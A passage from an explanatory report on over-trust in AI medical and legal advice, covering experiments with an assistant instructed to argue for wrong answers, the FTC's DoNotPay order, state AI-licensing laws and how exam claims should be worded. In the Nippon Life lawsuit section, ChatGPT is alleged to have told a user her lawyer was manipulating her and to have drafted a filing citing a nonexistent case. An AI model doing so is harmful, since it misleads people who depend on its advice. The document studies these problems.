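The experiments above suggest that people rate an answer lower when they know it came from an AI, but they may rate it far too highly when they don't know. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), which NEJM AI published in 2025, researchers took 150 questions and doctors' answers from a website where patients consult physicians. A language model answered the same questions, and four physicians judged whether each of its answers was accurate. The researchers classed 56% of the model's answers as high accuracy and 44% as low.

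The 300 participants were divided among three experiments, with 100 people in each. In the first, people tried to tell whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, but were quite confident in both their right and wrong guesses.

The best-known result comes from the second experiment, in which people rated answers without knowing who had written them. They gave the low-accuracy AI answers about the same marks as the doctors' answers for validity, trustworthiness and completeness. They also said they would probably follow the advice, including advice that could harm them or lead them to seek care they didn't need. Only 96 of the 300 participants passed the screening, and the comparison is based on those 96.

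The "low accuracy" group also includes answers that weren't plainly wrong. When judging whether an answer was accurate, the four physicians could say yes, maybe or no, and an answer with three maybes and one yes still went into the low group. Some of the low-accuracy answers that participants liked may have been vague or incomplete, without any physician calling them inaccurate.

The comparison with doctors also favored the AI because the doctors had written quick replies for a website, some with typing errors and awkward phrasing. People in the first experiment found the AI's answers easier to understand. The result is therefore a poor guide to how an AI's answers compare with what a doctor says in a consultation, but it is good evidence that people without medical training can't reliably detect a weak answer by reading it, so they depend on what they hear about the system's accuracy.

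The third experiment, in which participants were told a source, is consistent with the nurse study. Participants trusted the high-accuracy AI answers more when the researchers attributed them to a doctor. Physicians showed a similar bias, rating AI answers higher when they didn't know the source. The same person can therefore be too suspicious of the label "AI nurse" and too easily convinced by a fluent answer, and raising or lowering people's general trust in AI would correct only one of these mistakes.

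### Whether experience corrects a first impression

A patient who was too impressed by an announcement might correct that impression by using the system. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reviews older experiments on this question. In some, including one by Yin and colleagues (2019), people relied more on a system when the researchers described it as more accurate. In others, people relied more on a system they had seen do well. However, the advice in these experiments was usually a bare recommendation or a fixed explanation, whereas a chatbot can also argue for its advice.

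In November 2026 Jones and colleagues reported four experiments in which participants talked with an AI assistant. The first three used only psychology students. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, which were so hard that they got only about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with the assistant, which ran on GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for, so in the first four conversations they could make it always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

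Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation and others didn't. The table shows how often the assistant changed their minds in the fifth conversation. In the first two experiments, that conversation was about a question participants were unsure of. In the third, it was about one they had answered correctly and with great confidence, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer.

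| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | Unsure, with feedback | Unsure, no feedback | Confident, with feedback | Confident, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% | not tested | not tested |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference. The figure was 48% for the assistant that was always wrong and 38% for the one that was always right, a gap that could be due to chance. With feedback, people learned to distrust the assistant that was always wrong, but not completely. After four errors in a row, it still persuaded 61% of those who were unsure, compared with about 40% who would have switched by chance.

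Participants tended to rely heavily on the assistant at first, and feedback about its errors reduced their reliance. Jones and colleagues had expected people to start out wary and gain trust as the assistant performed well. People who choose to consult a chatbot may already trust it highly. An impressive exam score would add to that trust, and only errors that they find out about would reduce it. Reliance started high even though the instructions had warned participants that the assistant might not always be correct, so general warnings like those many chatbots display seem to be a weak substitute for feedback.

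Even without feedback, people had some ability to tell when the assistant was wrong. In the first conversation, before it had any record, the assistant persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the right answer and 57% when it argued for the wrong one. Participants had firm views on these early questions, which may have helped them spot a bad argument. This is less likely to help patients, who usually ask about something because they don't know the answer.

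The experiments were also harsher than ordinary use, because the model was instructed to persuade people of false answers, whereas a normal assistant is usually meant to give correct ones. But an assistant that is always wrong should be the easiest kind to catch, because users see many more errors to learn from than they would with one that is usually right.

Suppose a model's exam score leads someone to expect sound legal advice 95% of the time, when the true rate is 70%. If they check five answers, the chance that all five are sound is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so most people would soon find a mistake. If the true rate is 90%, that chance is 59%, and most people would find nothing to change their minds. Experience can correct a large error in trust fairly quickly, but only for someone who checks the answers. A rare mistake that does serious harm may take years to show up.

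Checking an AI's advice is even harder in medicine, because many illnesses get better whether or not the advice was good. Someone who stays at home with a headache and recovers may credit the chatbot that told them to rest. Participants in the Oxford trial never learned their results, which may be why GPT-4o's users were still willing to recommend language models.

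## What evidence a claim of professional competence needs

People who can't check an AI's advice depend on what its developer tells them about it, so it matters what evidence the developer needs before making a claim. American consumer law has a rule about such evidence. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, applied it to DoNotPay, which sold an online service as "the world's first robot lawyer".

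### What DoNotPay sold

DoNotPay began in 2015 as a chatbot for fighting traffic tickets and later expanded to other legal problems, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. Subscribers typically paid $36 every two months. The adverts reproduced in the FTC's *Complaint* promised subscribers that they could "sue anyone at the press of a button" and get an "ironclad" letter demanding compensation. DoNotPay's website also quoted the Los Angeles Times as calling the robot lawyer's abilities astonishingly similar to those of human lawyers. The quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece in a section of the newspaper's website where young people post their own work.

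The FTC alleged that the service did far less than this. A subscriber who wanted to sue over an assault gave the chatbot a "short phrase" about what happened. The chatbot asked whether the subscriber had further questions or concerns, and gave the same irrelevant reply whatever the subscriber wrote. It produced a half-page letter containing the phrase, a demand for money and a warning that a court case could be costly. A lawyer would at least have asked when the assault took place, since the right to sue can expire.

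DoNotPay had built the service partly on OpenAI's ChatGPT. According to the FTC, the company never tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer. Its employees had not checked the quality of most of the documents and advice, and it had hired no lawyers to do so. The FTC mainly charged that DoNotPay's claims were false, misleading or unsubstantiated. Making the claims without adequate evidence was itself a violation, so the FTC didn't have to measure how often the letters were wrong.

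DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the charges, so no court ruled on them. A spokesperson said the complaint concerned a few hundred of the company's millions of customers and services it had discontinued long ago.

### What the order forbids

The FTC (2025) approved the final order in January 2025 by five votes to none. DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and email everyone who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The email, printed in the FTC's *Decision and Order*, said that the FTC considered some of the adverts false and poorly supported, and that the company had stopped making those claims. It gave no advice to people who might already have signed a contract the service had written.

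The order bars DoNotPay from advertising that a product works like a human lawyer, or performs any other professional service, such as medicine or accounting, like a professional, unless the company already has "competent and reliable evidence" that this is true. The evidence must draw on the expertise of professionals in the field. Qualified people must have gathered and judged it objectively, using methods that the profession generally accepts as accurate.

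The order against DoNotPay also requires the evidence for a claim to be sufficient in light of all the relevant and reliable evidence, and the company has to keep any results that contradict a claim for five years after it last makes the claim. A company under such an order couldn't run five tests and rely only on the best one. The order lasts 20 years but binds only DoNotPay.

Two advocacy groups had asked for more, one for clear disclaimers that the legal advice might be inaccurate and the other for audits before and after a product's release. The FTC (2025) declined both requests, replying that DoNotPay would need evidence before making any claim. That requirement covers advertising, but a company that makes no claims about its letters doesn't need evidence that they are good.

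### Substantiation

Substantiation is the legal term for having adequate evidence before making a claim. Under a policy statement by the FTC (1984), an advertiser needs a "reasonable basis" for every objective claim about a product before the advert appears. The amount of evidence needed depends on the product, the type of claim, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of testing it, and what experts in the field would expect. An advertiser that writes "tests prove" must have at least the proof it claims to have.

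Advertisers are also responsible for what an advert implies, if the interpretation is reasonable. The FTC may use consumer surveys to find out how much proof people expect behind a claim. Evidence gathered after the advert appears doesn't excuse the advertiser, though the FTC often drops a case if the claim turns out to be true.

### Would a bar exam score have been enough?

GPT-4's bar exam pass would not have been an adequate defence of DoNotPay's adverts. The company's best argument would have been that the legal profession accepts the exam as a test of competence, but the profession does so only alongside other requirements, usually including a law degree. GPT-4 had also received complete questions and carefully chosen instructions in the exam, while DoNotPay's service worked from a short phrase, which is too little for even an excellent lawyer to write a good letter.

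The score would have supported a narrower advert, such as "our service uses a model that passed a simulated bar exam", if the service used that model. But if a survey found that many customers took this to mean that the service could handle their case as a lawyer would, and the FTC considered that a reasonable reading, DoNotPay would also have needed evidence that it could. The experiments on projection of human difficulty suggest that some customers would read the advert this way, although the participants didn't see any adverts.

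A direct test would have been fairly simple. DoNotPay could have taken a sample of subscribers' cases, asked lawyers to write letters for them, and had other lawyers compare those letters with the service's without knowing which was which. It would have needed a larger sample to check for serious mistakes. If the lawyers had found none in 300 of the service's letters, the company could have been 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of its letters contained one.

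If a lawyer charged $200 an hour and took 20 minutes to check each letter (both figures are invented), checking 300 letters would cost $20,000, about what 93 subscribers paid in a year. This low cost and the harm that a defective legal letter can do are both reasons to require such a test.

### Titles and licences

A product can also suggest competence through a title. California's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) prohibits an AI product's advertising or functionality from suggesting that its health advice comes from a licensed human professional. It also applies the state's existing limits on professional titles to AI developers. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation, and licensing boards can ask a court to stop it.

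California law already prohibited misleading advertising and false claims to hold a qualification. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), says the bill was meant to make it "crystal clear" that such laws cover AI, after reports of chatbots claiming to be licensed doctors and psychologists.

AB 489 would probably not prevent a company from advertising an exam score. A claim such as "Our AI answered 97% of medical licensing questions correctly" doesn't suggest that the AI has a licence or that a human is answering, even if readers conclude that it is as good as a doctor. General law on misleading advertising is more relevant to that conclusion. AB 489 also covers only health professions, so it wouldn't apply to an AI lawyer.

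By November 2026 seven states had gone further and banned AI therapy chatbots, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026). Unlike a substantiation rule, a ban gives a developer no way to earn permission by showing that its product works. California's legislature considered a bill that would have banned advertising chatbots as therapy (Ibarra, 2026, *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice*), but the governor vetoed it (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)*).

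Another Californian law, SB 503, will give hospitals more of the information they need to judge a product. From January 2027, developers of AI that supports clinical decisions must document how they evaluated its performance and limitations, and give this documentation to the organisations that use it. The law is mainly meant to reduce bias. In *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*, the law firm Reed Smith predicts that these organisations will welcome the documentation, because developers have generally been unwilling to provide it.

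### A lawsuit over practising without a licence

In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life (2026) sued OpenAI in Illinois, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence. According to the insurer, a woman who had settled a disability claim wanted to reopen it, and her lawyer told her she couldn't. She showed his reply to ChatGPT, which replied that he was manipulating her. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case. The court denied the motion, and she then used ChatGPT to write dozens more filings, including one that cited a case that does not exist.

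Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*, a commentary on the case, says the insurer blames OpenAI's bar exam marketing for the woman's belief that ChatGPT could act as her lawyer. The insurer doesn't make that argument in its complaint, which mentions the exam only once, to point out that ChatGPT scored 297 but has no licence. The complaint therefore provides no evidence that an exam claim misled her.

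The case was still pending in October 2026, when Kalish (2026) pointed out in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* that the insurer had sued under a law written for unlicensed individuals. Illinois also has a 1917 law banning corporations from providing legal services, which seems a better fit. If the court decides that ChatGPT needed a licence, better test results would not help OpenAI, because a licence is required regardless of competence.

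FTC commissioner Andrew Ferguson supported the case against DoNotPay in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024). But he doubted that the public would benefit from aggressively enforcing lawyers' monopoly against a system that gives accurate legal advice, or against one whose maker honestly advertises it as something less. This makes sense for people who can't afford a lawyer, provided they understand what "something less" means. Otherwise an honest advert won't protect them from relying on the system too much.

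### Advertising and research reports

The FTC continues to pursue false claims about AI, and in August 2026 it finalised orders requiring three firms to pay a total of $930,000 over claims about an AI marketing service (FTC, 2026). But its substantiation policy covers advertising, and the DoNotPay order covers advertising, promotion and sales. OpenAI made its bar exam claim in a technical report. These rules probably don't cover a report that describes an experiment without trying to sell anything, or a newspaper headline about it.

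The boundary between research and advertising isn't sharp, because companies often publish research and launch products together, as Casetext did with GPT-4's exam result and its legal assistant. A company that copies a sentence from a technical report onto a sales page is advertising, and it needs evidence for whatever the sentence implies there. OpenEvidence's announcement of a perfect medical exam score is closer to advertising than OpenAI's report was, because the announcement described how widely clinicians used the company's product.

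### The Stanford proposal

Claims in research reports need a check that doesn't depend on advertising law. Salaudeen and colleagues propose a three-step check in their guide for policymakers.

The first step is to decide whether a claim concerns something directly measurable, such as accuracy in arithmetic, or something abstract, such as intelligence. The next is to state exactly what the claim says. The last is to ask whether the evidence supports it, by considering five kinds of validity:

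- Content validity: does the test cover all the relevant cases?
- Criterion validity: do its results agree with an established standard?
- Construct validity: does it measure the intended ability, and not something else, such as skill at taking tests?
- External validity: do the results hold in other settings?
- Consequential validity: does the test take account of the effects of interpreting and using its results?

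The table applies this approach to OpenAI's statement about GPT-4's bar exam result. OpenAI made the first two claims, and a reader might infer the others.

| Claim | Evidence from the exam | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 can pass the bar exam | A total well above the pass mark | Little, though independent marking would make the total more reliable |
| GPT-4 is in the top 10% of test-takers | A score with no stated reference group | The scores of a suitable group |
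| GPT-4 can draft documents for clients | Two practical tasks with all the materials supplied | Blind comparisons with lawyers' work on real files |
| GPT-4 can do a lawyer's job | Knowledge of the law and some writing skill | A list of what the job involves, and tests of each part |

The claim about drafting documents illustrates the five questions. On content, two tasks can't represent the range of documents clients need. On external validity, real files may be incomplete or contradictory. To test criterion validity, researchers would need to compare exam scores with an accepted measure of good drafting. They could give the exam and a set of real drafting jobs to a dozen models, including some that fail the exam, and see whether the higher scorers draft better. If they did, a new model's exam score would be some evidence of how well it drafts.

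The proposal doesn't settle how much evidence is enough, and Salaudeen and colleagues describe their ratings of a science test as subjective. The proposal is most useful for replacing an abstract claim with a measurable one. "Works like a lawyer" is hard to test, but a company can count how many of its letters a lawyer would send without changes. Salaudeen and colleagues also recommend requiring an AI system's developer to state which claims its tests support, and why, before anyone deploys the system in a critical field such as healthcare. This requirement would cover some cases that advertising law misses.

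### A better version of OpenAI's sentence

With the details that Katz and colleagues published and the percentiles that Martínez later calculated, a full version of the claim could read:

GPT-4 scored about 297 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, enough to pass in every jurisdiction that uses the exam. Over 18 runs with different instructions, it correctly answered an average of 76% of the multiple-choice questions on an official practice exam. Two of the researchers marked its answers to the July 2022 essays and practical tasks, knowing that a machine had written them. It scored higher overall than about 68% of July test-takers in Illinois, but its written answers, its weakest section, ranked near the middle of that group. OpenAI found no exact copies of the questions in the training data, but its search could have missed reworded ones. The exam did not test whether GPT-4 can find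 real precedents, question a client or notice that a file is incomplete.

This belongs in the body of a technical report. For the abstract, one sentence would do:

> GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam, which did not test whether it can find real precedents or advise a client.

The short version leaves out the percentile, so readers lose a rough idea of how GPT-4 compares with law graduates. But including it would require stating the reference group, which takes up space. The short version also lists two specific things that the exam didn't test. OpenAI's warning was more general, so a lawyer couldn't tell from it which situations to worry about.

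### Objections to careful wording

It is safer to make the main claim modest than to correct an impressive one with a caveat, because many readers never see the caveats. Headline writers leave them out, as they did with OpenAI's. If one cut the second half of the short version above, the remaining words, "GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam", would still be true. The original sentence, by contrast, gave journalists a percentile that most of them could not check.

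A careful company may also lose attention to a rival that announces a perfect score. Rules that require advertisers to substantiate their claims reduce this disadvantage in adverts, because they apply to both companies. Journals and conferences could require authors to state in the abstract, as well as the methods, who marked an exam and which group a percentile refers to. Neither measure would stop a company from making a bold claim in a report on its own website.

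Too many caveats can also hide what a system does well. Someone facing eviction who can't afford a lawyer may be better off with a good model than with no help, and a long list of untested skills could discourage them from using it. Lina Khan and Melissa Holyoak, two of the FTC commissioners who voted for the DoNotPay settlement, wrote that the case shouldn't discourage cheaper alternatives to lawyers. A fair statement should report success as plainly as limits, and mention only the limits that matter for how people are likely to use the system. For example, few users need to know that the bar exam doesn't test whether GPT-4 can cross-examine a witness.

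There is only indirect evidence on whether better wording changes readers' conclusions. In the heart monitor experiment, patients responded much more to the stated performance than to the kind of validation behind it, so describing the evidence may do little to make readers more cautious about an impressive figure. But the way researchers presented an AI did affect how many people gave it every maths problem.

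Neither experiment compared different wordings of the same exam result. Researchers could adapt the proposed test of exam headlines to do so, by showing people OpenAI's sentence, the full version or the short one. The best wording would bring people's estimates of GPT-4's success at legal tasks closest to the real rates, which might mean raising some estimates and lowering others. A company could run the same experiment on an advert before publishing it, to find out which claims its customers think it is making.
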